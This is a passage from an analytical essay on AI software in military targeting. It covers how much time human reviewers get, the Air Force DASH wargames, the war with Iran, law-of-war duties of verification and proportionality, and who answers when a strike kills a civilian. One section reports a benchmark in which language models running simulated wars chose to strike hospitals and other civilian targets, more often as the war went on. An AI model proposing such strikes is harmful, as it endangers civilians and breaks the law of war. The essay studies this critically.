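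One thousand decisions an hour is a goal, not a measured rate, and each decision gets 72 seconds only if all 20 people do nothing but review. If five of them reviewed while the rest ran the sensors and the software, each decision would get 18 seconds. If each decision covered a plan with eight strikes, even 72 seconds would leave only nine seconds per strike.

Faster planning can give reviewers more time or less, depending on how many strikes the commander or her superiors ask for. Suppose each strike plan takes one person 19 minutes to make by hand and 5 minutes to review, so 20 people can finish 50 plans an hour. Software then cuts the 19 minutes to one. If they are still asked for 50 plans an hour, they can spend 23 minutes reviewing each. If they keep each review at 5 minutes, they can finish 200. If they are asked for 1,000, they have 12 seconds to review each.

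A headquarters with 20 reviewers and 1,000 plans an hour can also divide the work differently.

| Arrangement | Time available | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads each plan | 72 seconds per plan | Hard plans get no more time than easy ones |
| Two reviewers read each plan separately | 36 seconds per reviewer | Both may miss the same mistake |
| Reviewers read plans in groups of ten | 12 minutes per group | One approval covers ten plans |
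| Reviewers read only the riskiest tenth | 12 minutes per risky plan | Nobody reads the other 900 |

Whether a second reviewer helps depends on how much accuracy each one loses by working faster. Suppose one reviewer with 72 seconds catches 30 percent of wrong plans. Two reviewers with 36 seconds each will together catch more than that as long as each still catches over 16 percent. This assumes their mistakes are unrelated, but two people looking at the same image with the same label will often miss the same things.

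Grouping plans helps when they share a background. A reviewer might spend 40 of her 72 seconds per plan on the map, the rules of engagement and where civilians live, which leaves 32 for the target. If ten plans share that background, she can learn it once and have 68 seconds for each target. She is also more likely to notice that two strikes together close both roads out of a village. But she then approves all ten plans with one click, and she could easily overlook a farm truck among nine launchers.

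Reviewing only the riskiest plans can catch far more wrong plans than reviewing all of them, or far fewer. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 plans are wrong, and that a reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each plan catches 90 percent of the wrong ones she reads. If the riskiest tenth contains 30 of the wrong plans, reviewers stop 27 of them, compared with 15 when they spend 72 seconds on every plan. If it contains only five, they stop four or five. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth stops more wrong plans when that tenth contains more than a third of them.

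A lot therefore depends on how the software defines risk. If it flags only the plans it is uncertain about, it will miss the farm truck that it labels a launcher with 96 percent confidence. It will catch more if it also flags anything near a clinic or a school. Officers would in practice be out of the loop on the other 900 plans, even if someone's name appeared on the approval.

### What the Air Force timed

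The DASH experiments are the most detailed public evidence on how software changes the speed of planning. Their figures differ greatly depending on whether the time is measured until a plan appears or until a person has decided.

In the first experiment, in April 2025, crews fought a simulated battle with their usual tools and then faced similar problems with software that four companies and an Air Force team had just written. The average decision took one-seventh as long with the software, according to Henley. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone did, produced three times as many valid solutions, and made about as many errors. Because every crew worked without the software first, practice may account for some of the improvement.

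If crews took a seventh as long over each decision and made twice as many, they spent about two-sevenths as much time deciding as before. That would have left them plenty of time to check the software's work, but Henley doesn't report whether they used it for that.

Officials gave several speeds for the second experiment. Colonel Ohlund said the software made recommendations 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold speedup from the number of plans people and software each made per minute. That figure measures how fast plans are produced, but a commander carries out only one, and choosing from the software's ten could take her longer than choosing from a staff's three.

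A single tool produced 6,000 solutions in an hour. One person reading them all would have had 0.6 seconds for each, so people have to rely on the software's ranking to rule out most of them. DefenseScoop reports that the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident. The software also sometimes produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

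Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who doubted that all the plans were viable, described the errors as subtle. He expected a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check that plans were viable and make the decision. Breaking Defense noted that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. The 400-fold figure doesn't include that work. The developers had only two weeks to build the software, though, and Claude said a system for real use would take longer.

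The third experiment suggests that planning by hand isn't safe either, since fewer than half of the plans people made under deliberate time pressure were viable. Participants had about 20 pages of briefing documents to read beforehand, and Ohlund told Breaking Defense that they often forgot or misremembered the contents. A headquarters that rejected the software would therefore still have many bad plans to catch. But the software's plans also needed finishing. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told Henley that some were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. She said this increased her trust in the system, which is reasonable if she kept checking for what the plans lacked.

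In the combined workflow of May 2026, a team finished five or six taskings in an hour, the time that one used to take. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) also quotes the experiment's research lead, Elizabeth Frost, on a "remarkable increase in the volume and quality" of plans in the second week. The team used the time it saved to complete more taskings, which may be what the organisers wanted. Each tasking took about ten minutes, and it is unclear how much of that time went on checking. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way, and he gave no figure for how many plans were sound.

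The software makes crews roughly five to seven times faster when the measured time includes a person's decision. The much larger figures are for the software working alone. A headquarters that plans for a 400-fold increase and keeps its human reviewers will have a very long queue of work waiting for review.

### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran is the main public evidence on pace in combat. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a reprint of the Washington Post's report, relies on three people familiar with the matter to describe AI's role in striking about 1,000 targets on the first day. It says that Maven drew insights from classified data and helped with real-time targeting and prioritizing targets, but it does not say that software chose all 1,000.

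*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts what two officials have said on the record about the software's role. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven matched units to targets and generated courses of action. Admiral Cooper said that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react". Both had reasons to praise the system, and Stanley was speaking at a Palantir conference.

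Estimates of how much difference Maven made are hard to reconcile. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites experts who say it was roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which American planners managed without Maven. These claims can't both be right about the number of strikes, but the tenfold figure might make more sense as a measure of output per analyst, since the 2003 targeting cell had more than 2,000 people.

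Twenty reviewers on duty for the whole 24 hours would have had about 29 minutes for each target. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, which would have given the same reviewers 84 minutes per target. Both target rates are far below the 1,000 decisions an hour that Army leaders hope for, so the totals alone don't prove that reviews were hasty. Two reviewers, though, would have had less than three minutes per target on the first day. Klare writes only that officers "supposedly" reviewed every target before a strike order.

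Officers may also have done much of the review for the first day before the war. Air missions normally need 72 hours of planning, so they had presumably picked many of the targets in advance and could have studied them for weeks. But an early review can go out of date, and extra time doesn't help a reviewer whose information is wrong. A preliminary military assessment attributed the strike on a girls' school in Minab, for example, to old maps.

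### Who sets the deadline

Sometimes the enemy determines how long a commander has to decide. The ship in the earlier example had 25 seconds to decide about an incoming missile, and its officers could not extend that. Drones are slower but can arrive in greater numbers. Suppose a radar detects 40 drones 15 kilometres from a base, approaching at 50 metres a second. They will arrive in five minutes, which gives an officer 7.5 seconds for each if she judges them one at a time. She can instead decide once that the whole swarm is hostile and leave the software to allocate the interceptors.

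An attacker who plans to destroy a factory or a radar station chooses when to strike. If she has 1,000 such targets and 20 reviewers, spreading the strikes over ten days instead of one gives the reviewers ten times as long. There may be good military reasons to strike all at once, because commanders hide and launchers move after the first explosions, and a surprise attack loses much of its value if it takes ten days. But reviewers can assess the targets before the attack begins, so on the day they need only enough time to check what has changed.

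Mobile targets fall in between. Suppose the launcher in the first table will drive away 20 minutes after a sensor first detects it. By hand, the strike would take 46 minutes even without review, so there would be no strike to decide on. With software it takes 19 minutes, which makes the strike possible but leaves a person only one minute to decide.

The attacker can extend that minute of review. If the kill web finds a weapon four minutes away instead of twelve, the commander can take nine minutes to review the target. The commander could also launch the distant missile after one minute, keep studying the images while it flies, and call it off if target 4 turns out to be a farm truck. That only works if the missile can be redirected in flight and the enemy hasn't jammed the link.

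It isn't known which of these situations most kill-web engagements would fall into. The White House's count for Iran included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Factories and many command posts don't move, but air defences often do. These three groups make up less than 40 percent of the 13,000 targets. The total counts targets in Iran and excludes the missiles and drones that American forces shot down, many of which left the defending crews very little time.

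These numbers suggest that the attacker could often set the pace of strikes on land, although a war against China or Russia might involve more mobile targets. The Pentagon could show whether this was true for Iran by publishing how long each target stayed in place and how long reviewers had to assess it. Without those figures, it is unclear whether an official who calls a strike urgent is referring to the enemy's movements or to his own side's schedule.

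### An exercise that would settle more

DASH compares crews without software to crews with it, so it can't isolate the effect of human approval. A better exercise would give every team the same software and the same battle and change only how plans are approved. Plans would go straight to the weapons in some runs, while in others an officer would have to approve each one within 30 seconds or within ten minutes. The opponent should be a live team that moves its launchers and lays traps, because a scripted enemy can't exploit a slow commander or software that is easy to deceive.

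Organisers would count launchers destroyed before they fired, losses on each side, and strikes on wrong targets, and report missile defence and attacks on land separately. Teams that kept human approval might lose more ships to missiles but do just as well against factories. That would support automatic fire for missile defence but weaken the case for using it in attacks on land. If those teams also did much worse in attacks on land, the argument that an adversary's speed justifies automatic fire would be much stronger than it is now.

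Such an exercise would have to be large. If 5 percent of strikes are wrong without approval and 3.5 percent with it, detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,800 strikes for each arrangement, which is 140 one-hour sessions of 20 strikes. Simulated strikes are cheap, though, and planting known errors would considerably reduce the number needed.

The Air Force already has much of the equipment it would need to test the effect of human approval. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH in which the rules of engagement changed during the battle and software recorded how each trial was going in real time. Her account includes no results on speed or accuracy. The Air Force would mainly have to add runs without human approval and publish the results.

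## Whether the law's judgments can be made when software composes an attack

Under the law of war, an officer with ten minutes to review a plan of attack must still check that each target is military, choose a way of striking it that spares civilians, weigh the remaining civilian harm against the military gain, and call off the strike if the facts change. When software composes the attack, it has already done some version of this work before she sees the plan. Whether she has complied with the law depends on how much of that work she can check and redo.

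### The rules and the people they bind

The main rules are in Articles 51, 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at military objectives. Article 52 defines these as objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If attackers doubt whether a house or a school is serving the enemy, they must presume that it isn't.

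The rule of proportionality in Article 51 prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the rule compares expectations, civilian deaths that nobody could have foreseen do not make an attack unlawful under the rule, but an attack expected to cause excessive harm is unlawful even if it kills nobody.

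Article 57 also requires precautions in attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify their targets and must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. According to the ICRC's casebook, however, the rules on attacks also exist in customary law, which covers civil wars as well as wars between states. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, traces the duty to take precautions to Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law. The United States has criticised that study's methods, but it accepts that distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions bind its forces.

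The US Law of War Manual gives American forces guidance on these rules. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised it to describe a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reports that a new section covers feasible precautions to verify targets. Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* adds that planners must decide in good faith on the information they have. The department also affirmed that the law doesn't stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". That is true, but speed alone doesn't excuse a commander who had time to verify a target and didn't.

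The duties to verify targets and to choose the means of attack fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A speaker at the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's Sanremo round table (IIHL 2021) argued that the duty of precaution covers people who have both the authority and the practical ability to take precautions. The speaker rejected some states' declarations that certain precautions bind only officers above a particular level of command. On the speaker's reading, an officer who sets the software's scoring weights on the morning of an attack helps to plan it. An engineer who wrote the software two years earlier probably doesn't, since she had no particular attack in mind.

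Many states define "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible", considering all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. A crew under missile attack is therefore expected to do less than a headquarters planning next week's strikes, and an army with better sensors is expected to do more than one with worse sensors.

Lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done in her position. In the 2003 Galić case, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described this standard as that of a reasonably well-informed person making "reasonable use of the information available". Orchestration software makes far more information available. If the commander could have opened a clear image of a farm truck with two clicks, a court might well find it unreasonable that she didn't. It would be harder to blame her for missing a safer plan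 among thousands that the software had discarded, unless the interface gave her a quick way to find it.

### Verifying targets with data of mixed age

The commander might see a single label for target 7, "launcher, 96 percent". The software may have built it from a radar return two minutes old, a drone image from Tuesday and a database entry from 2015. If the screen shows only the time of the latest update, she can't tell that some of the data behind the label is more than ten years old.

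Old information seems to have caused the American strike on a school at Minab, which killed almost 170 people, most of them children, on the first day of the war with Iran. The Iranian military had once occupied the building. Officials said in RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* that the US government had intelligence that it had become a school, but that this never reached the strike's planners. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos*, maps clearly labelled the school and satellite images showed a children's sports field. It therefore seems that planners could feasibly have caught the error.

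A human staff can also lose a report, and what the officials describe could have happened without AI. But a kill web would copy an outdated label to every headquarters that uses the track. Designers could reduce this risk by showing the age of each piece of evidence and requiring a fresh look whenever the identification depends on old evidence.

The percentage can also mislead. Suppose the 96 percent is the software's accuracy in tests, and it searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, 10 of which are launchers. It will correctly label about 10 launchers, but it will also mislabel 4 percent of the other 990 vehicles, or about 40, as launchers. A vehicle labeled "launcher" then has only about a one-in-five chance of being one, which hardly overcomes the presumption that it is civilian.

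A second look with the same accuracy would raise that chance to about 85 percent if the two looks were independent. But two programs examining the same blurred image aren't independent, and neither are two databases that copied the same old entry. To verify a target, the commander needs to know how many independent observations support the label, and she can't learn this from a fused score.

### Choosing the means that spare civilians

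An attacker has a legal duty to choose the means of attack that minimise civilian harm. This requires comparing the options, and the software has usually done that already. Suppose it deducts 10 points for each expected civilian death and 3 for each minute of delay. A large warhead expected to kill 1.5 civilians loses 15 points. A small one that arrives four minutes later and is expected to kill 0.5 loses 5 points for the deaths and 12 for the delay, or 17 in total. The software therefore ranks the large warhead higher, even though it is expected to kill more civilians.

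This ranking might be defensible when the target is a launcher about to fire. But a four-minute delay makes no difference when the target is a radar that has stood on the same hill for a month, so the smaller warhead is feasible and the law requires it. If the designers chose the 3-point penalty with launchers in mind and the software applies it to every target, the commander may never learn that a safer option existed. A simple remedy would be to reserve one of the three places on her screen for the workable plan with the lowest expected civilian harm.

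Software could also help attackers obey a rule that human staffs find hard to apply. When several targets would give a similar advantage, Article 57 requires attackers to choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. With eight weapons and ten targets, software can compare all 45 choices of which two to leave out, which a staff would rarely have time to do. The United States doesn't regard this rule as customary law, so American designers might not include it.

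### Weighing harm strike by strike

A commander might try to limit civilian harm by giving the software a ceiling for the whole plan. Suppose she allows up to six expected civilian deaths across eight strikes, and the software produces these two plans.

| Target | Expected deaths, plan A | Expected deaths, plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Target 4, a launcher about to fire | 3 | 1 |
| Target 2, a spare radar, switched off | 0 | 4 |
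| The other six targets | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **6** |

Both plans meet the ceiling. In plan B, the software assigns its most precise weapons to other targets and a large bomb to the spare radar. Four deaths are probably excessive for that target, and the lives saved elsewhere can't make up for them, because the law requires a judgment about each attack. Plan A uses a precise weapon on the radar when using it at target 4 could have spared two people, so the plan may breach the duty to minimise harm.

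The commander could instead follow plan B but leave the radar alone, which would reduce the expected deaths from six to two. A program that awards points for every target destroyed, and deducts none for deaths below the ceiling, would rank this option below both plans.

Defenders of a ceiling can reply that one attack may consist of several strikes. When they ratified the Protocol, Britain and several other states declared that military advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. This makes sense if the strikes depend on each other, as when destroying a radar lets aircraft reach a launcher. But destroying the spare radar does nothing for the other seven strikes, and the software doesn't make all eight a single attack by putting them in one plan.

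Military advantage can also depend on facts the software doesn't have. With the weights from the earlier example, destroying a launcher earns 40 points and each expected civilian death costs 10, so a strike expected to kill three civilians scores 10 and goes ahead. Suppose another force sank the ship carrying the launcher's missiles the day before. If the launcher has nothing left to fire, destroying it might be worth only 15 points, and the same strike would score minus 15. The commander may also want to leave a radar alone because her side is feeding it false signals, and secrecy rules could keep that fact out of the software.

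A captain who drew up the same plan might not know about the ship or the false signals either. But his colonel would, and she could notice the problem without converting it into points. With software, headquarters would have to update the value of each target as the campaign changed. It would help if each value had an expiry time, so that yesterday's 40 points couldn't be used to justify a strike today. Whoever changes the value from 40 to 15 also needs to understand that the number may determine whether three people are killed.

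### When the weapon or the facts change

Suppose the commander approves weapon 3 against target 5, with one expected civilian death. Weapon 3 breaks down, and the software substitutes weapon 6, whose blast is lethal within 30 metres instead of 15. Doubling the radius quadruples the area. If civilians are spread evenly around the target, the expected deaths rise from one to four, and nobody has judged whether four would be excessive.

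A limit that refers every change of weapon type to a person would catch this substitution, but not an identical weapon that arrives 40 minutes later, when a bakery next door is opening. A better rule would have the software recalculate the expected harm after every change and refer any increase to a person. The software would also have to check the target that lost its weapon, because taking weapon 6 from target 8 changes that attack too.

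The duty to cancel an attack depends on someone noticing that the facts have changed. The Protocol requires cancellation when a problem "becomes apparent", but doesn't specify to whom. If a drone's camera records a school bus beside target 5 and nobody is watching the feed, a lawyer could argue that nothing has become apparent. But that reading would reward attackers for not looking, and Article 57 also requires them to take constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation.

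Orchestration software can move a sensor away from a target before the weapon hits, leaving operators no way to notice a change there, such as a bus arriving. Once a drone has confirmed the position of target 5, for example, an allocation program may send it to target 9 while the weapon is still three minutes from impact. Designers could prevent this by keeping a sensor on each target until the weapon hits, although that would leave fewer sensors to search for new targets. The web would also need a way to redirect or abort the weapon so that operators could respond to what the sensor showed.

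### Whether limits can settle proportionality in advance

Much of the legal dispute concerns commanders who set limits and never see the individual strikes. Supporters point out that commanders already judge attacks in advance, as when an officer approves an artillery barrage the evening before it begins. Article 57 requires the people who decide on an attack to form an expectation about its effects, but doesn't specify how far in advance they may do so. Some lawyers go further and argue that the article requires an analysis rather than human judgment, and that machines might one day do this analysis at least as well as people.

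The US Law of War Manual's position supports advance limits. It treats the law as binding the people who use a weapon, so the weapon itself needn't make legal judgments. According to the manual, though, people who use more sophisticated autonomous functions may have to take greater precautions, such as monitoring the weapon or having it switch itself off after a set time.

Critics doubt that anyone can express a proportionality judgment as a number. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that relying too much on computational models could displace the contextual judgment that the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. Dorsey draws on the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, who warns that the way software presents choices changes how people decide.

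During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces needed approval from the defense secretary or the president for a strike expected to kill 30 civilians, according to the sources that Drinkall cites. This "non-combatant casualty value" determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful. Dorsey worries that commanders with such a number in mind come to see any lower toll as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

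Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, express similar concerns about precautions and argue that lawyers have paid too little attention to software that makes recommendations. A judgment that was right when the commander set her limits can also be wrong by the time the weapon arrives, as in the ICRC's example of a bus that carries troops and later only civilians.

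The critics are right about difficult cases, but many attacks aren't difficult. A commander can reasonably settle proportionality in advance if even the worst strike her limits permit would be lawful. That strike combines the most civilian deaths she allows with the least valuable target she allows. A limit of two deaths per strike fails this test if the software may also attack spare radars. A limit close to zero passes if the estimates of civilian deaths are sound, but they often leave out secondary explosions and deaths that follow when a strike cuts the power to a hospital.

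Suppose five of the eight strikes each have an expected toll below 0.1 deaths, and the commander lets the software allocate those. She can then spend ten minutes on the other three, or 200 seconds each instead of 75. This would be a sensible use of advance limits. But small harms add up, and a hundred strikes at 0.1 would be expected to kill ten people. A ceiling on total expected deaths is therefore a useful addition to a judgment on each attack, but not a replacement for it.

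### When using the software becomes a duty

If software can reduce civilian harm, attackers may have a legal duty to use it. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that automation could make commanders more aware of civilians and improve their estimates of a strike's effects. Assaad and Dorsey's *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) reports similar claims from the technology's supporters. Even critics see some benefits, and HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) accepts that these tools can give commanders a better picture of the battlefield.

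The legal argument rests on the word "feasible". Nobody can read 10,000 reports in 20 minutes, so the law doesn't require it. If a program can search them in seconds for signs of civilians, "everything feasible" may come to include running that search. The US Air Force already uses such a program, Palantir's Target Workbench. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes its optional AI, which can scan data for civilians or civilian infrastructure at risk. If a search like this could have found the report that the building in Minab had become a school, skipping the search would be very hard to justify.

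This argument is persuasive for a check that is quick and reliable, but weaker for one that raises too many false alarms. If the program flagged 300 of 1,000 targets and 290 of the warnings were false, checking those 290 at five minutes each would take about 24 hours of work. The duty should also be to run the search and look into its warnings, not to treat a target as safe to attack because the program found nothing. Since the law doesn't oblige a country to buy such tools, a poorer army would have lighter duties than a rich one.

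So far, the Pentagon seems to be using AI partly to replace people who protected civilians. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and the equivalent staff at Central Command went from ten to one, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Troops now use Maven and a program called AskSage to assess the civilian environment.

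The argument from feasibility supports adding a program to the existing checks, but it supports removing nine out of ten analysts only if someone shows that the program catches what they would have caught. The April 2026 targeting doctrine contains new material on reducing civilian harm, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, but somebody has to put it into practice. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the cuts may have broken the law, and RecentlyHeard reports that about five months into the war officials were considering restoring up to half of the posts.

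### Legal review of software without a warhead

Lawyers can also examine a system before anyone uses it. When a country studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", Article 36 in ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* requires the country to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Article 36 doesn't bind the United States, but US policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

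Whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems is unsettled. The argument for including them is that the drafters wouldn't have added "means or method of warfare" to "weapon" unless the phrase covered more than weapons. Software that picks targets, weapons and timing for a whole force surely changes how that force fights. The argument against is that armies have always used maps, files and calculators without reviewing them as weapons.

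Defenders of Israeli practice make a version of the second argument. An article in JUSTICE, a Jewish lawyers' journal, states that Israel's military uses AI only early on, to gather intelligence, and that experts later verify the facts and the legality of each attack. If so, the software resembles an intelligence file more than a weapon. But the experts' check protects civilians only if they see the original evidence.

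*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two kinds of system by their effect on the decision to use force and by how much of the targeting process they cover. These would be sensible criteria for deciding which systems to review. A program that fuses tracks, ranks targets and assigns weapons would need a review even if a person approves every strike, but one that translates radio messages could go without.

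Such a review could rarely find the software lawful or unlawful in every use, because with 20 seconds per target for each officer, the same program might be lawful over open sea and unlawful over a town. Reviewers could attach conditions, such as a minimum time per target, a list of weapons the software may assign, and a ban on substitutions that raise expected harm. They would also have to test what the software proposes, particularly if it includes a language model.

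### What three language models chose to attack

Drinkall's 2025 benchmark is an early example of such a test. In each simulation, one language model controlled six fictional countries during a 14-day air war. Every day, each country could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on plainly civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 each ran 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

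LLaMA attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, only about 1.4 percent of the 252 actions its six countries could take. GPT-4o averaged 1.50, between Gemini and LLaMA, but only the difference between Gemini and LLaMA was statistically clear. The region made little difference to civilian strikes.

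The models became more dangerous as the simulated war went on. During the first four days, an average of 2.5 percent of simulations included a civilian strike each day, compared with 25.3 percent during the last five. Expected deaths from each dual-use or civilian strike also rose, from 16.5 to 27.7. A legal review that tested only single recommendations would miss this pattern.

These results apply only to those three models under those conditions. Half of the 30 actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The published prompts included an instruction to treat choices as affecting human lives, but didn't mention the law of war. The expected tolls come from some of the deadliest recorded attacks of each type, so they are useful for comparisons but not as forecasts. The paper's lists of civilian targets are also inconsistent, with an airport in one and a school in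 another. Drinkall didn't test human officers in the same simulation, so it is unclear whether they would have done better.

A useful follow-up would be to repeat the simulations with the legal rules in the prompt and see whether the civilian strikes stop. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models against American military rules more directly, using 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and ethics regulations. It found systematic failures and large differences among 21 commercial and open-source models, both newer and older. But a model that answers questions about proportionality correctly might still propose plan B, which hits only military targets and keeps the total under the ceiling but is likely to kill four people to destroy a spare radar.

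## Who answers when a software-built kill chain errs

Suppose the commander approves a plan that includes target 7, and a missile kills the driver of the farm truck. His family ask who is to blame. Analysts, engineers, staff officers, the commander and a weapon crew all contributed, and each can truthfully point to someone else whose mistake mattered as much.

### Many hands, a gap and a crumple zone

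The political scientist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson argued that officials should answer for what they themselves contributed and could have done differently. He rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming the whole organisation equally.

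In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a problem he called the responsibility gap. People can fairly answer for a machine if they control it and can predict what it will do. But a machine that learns may act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted, so blaming them seems unfair, and blaming the machine is pointless. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007. He argued that neither the programmer, nor the commanding officer, nor the machine could fairly answer for what a highly autonomous weapon did. Since he thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

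The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

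The problem of many hands arises when too many people are each partly to blame, a responsibility gap when nobody is, and a moral crumple zone when the wrong person gets the blame. Writers sometimes confuse the three. Drinkall, for example, cites Matthias, who wrote about the responsibility gap, for the worry that teams of humans and AI spread agency in ways that obscure responsibility, which is closer to Thompson's problem of many hands.

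The problem of many hands fits a kill web best, because most of the errors in the ten-target example are ordinary oversights that somebody could have foreseen, such as an old database entry or a delay penalty that the designers chose with launchers in mind. The responsibility gap applies mainly to the parts that learn. Engineers may be unable to explain why a classifier labeled this particular truck as a launcher, but they can measure how often it makes that mistake, and an official decided that the rate was acceptable, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The moral crumple zone describes what could happen after the strike, when investigators may blame the approving officer because the log contains no one else's name.

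### Seven steps to the farm truck

The truck stands in a yard that the enemy used as a missile depot until 2015. The database still lists the yard as a depot. The classifier labels the truck a launcher with 96 percent confidence, the ranking rule puts it seventh out of ten, and the chain builder assigns weapon 6 to it. Four minutes before impact, a drone photographs hay bales in the back of the truck, but the data link fails and the picture arrives too late. By then the commander has approved the plan after 40 seconds, and the crew have fired.

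| Part | Who set it up | What they could have known | What record would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry | The intelligence agency that maintains it | The depot closed in 2015 | The date of the last check, and any warning that a new one was overdue |
| Classifier | A vendor's engineers, and the officials who accepted their work | How often it mistakes trucks for launchers | Test results, the model version and the image it used |
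| Ranking rule | Engineers, and the staff officers who set the weights | Old entries earned as many points as fresh ones | The weights in force that day, and who last changed them |
| Chain builder | A second vendor, and the headquarters that joined the tools | It treated the label as a fact | What the classifier passed on, and the discarded plans |
| Data link | Signals troops and a network contractor | The link had failed twice that morning | When each message left and when it arrived |
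| Approving officer | Superiors who trained her and set the pace | The image showed a farm truck | What her screen showed, what she opened and for how long |
| Weapon crew | Their own service | Very little, if they received only coordinates | The order as they received it |

The approving officer could have caught the mistake most easily, because two clicks would have opened the image. Automation bias may explain why she didn't, but so may the pace her superiors chose, which gave her 40 seconds for eight strikes. The crew had almost no chance of catching it.

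Sharing the work can also make people less careful. Suppose the people responsible for each of the first six parts independently have a 30 percent chance of noticing the error. The chance that all six miss it is about 12 percent. If their only lapse is to trust the other five to check, and that lowers each one's chance of noticing the error to 10 percent, all six will miss it 53 percent of the time.

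### Whether anyone could trace the cause

In the Marine Corps Gazette (2023), Major Chris Pavlak, a Marine intelligence officer, argues that a kill web may make human agency nearly impossible to trace. People and machines in the web keep influencing one another until the whole behaves in ways that no part would alone. Courts, he writes, look for a causal link between a person's act and the harm, and for evidence of what that person foresaw or intended. He doubts that anyone could trace such a link through a web or separate the machine's part from the human's.

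The usual legal test for causation is whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act. Suppose the software lists any object that scores more than 50 points. The old depot entry gives the truck 55 points and the launcher label gives it 60, so either error alone would have put the truck on the list. The agency, which didn't correct the entry, and the vendor, whose classifier mislabeled the truck, can each say truthfully that the strike would have gone ahead without their mistake.

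Lawyers can answer this with the case of two people who carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house. Courts generally hold both liable if either fire would have been enough. Software can also make errors easier to trace. Investigators with the same data, model version and settings can rerun the program with the entry corrected, then with the label corrected, then with both corrected.

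Pavlak's argument is stronger where the software learns from its users. If the ranking program raises the scores of targets like those the commander approved last week, her approvals helped produce today's list. Investigators can rerun the program, but they can't find out what she would have approved from a different list. His argument therefore shows that tracing will sometimes fail, not that it is "nearly impossible".

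As a remedy, he suggests using blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards, to identify risks early and review them. Such a ledger could prove that nobody changed a log after a bad strike, but not that the entries were true in the first place. It would preserve the 2015 depot entry unchanged.

### Six legal routes

Criminal law is the most serious way to hold someone responsible, and the hardest to use. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. A commander who mistook a civilian truck for a launcher did neither. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower bar in the Galić case, holding that recklessness could be enough but negligence could not.

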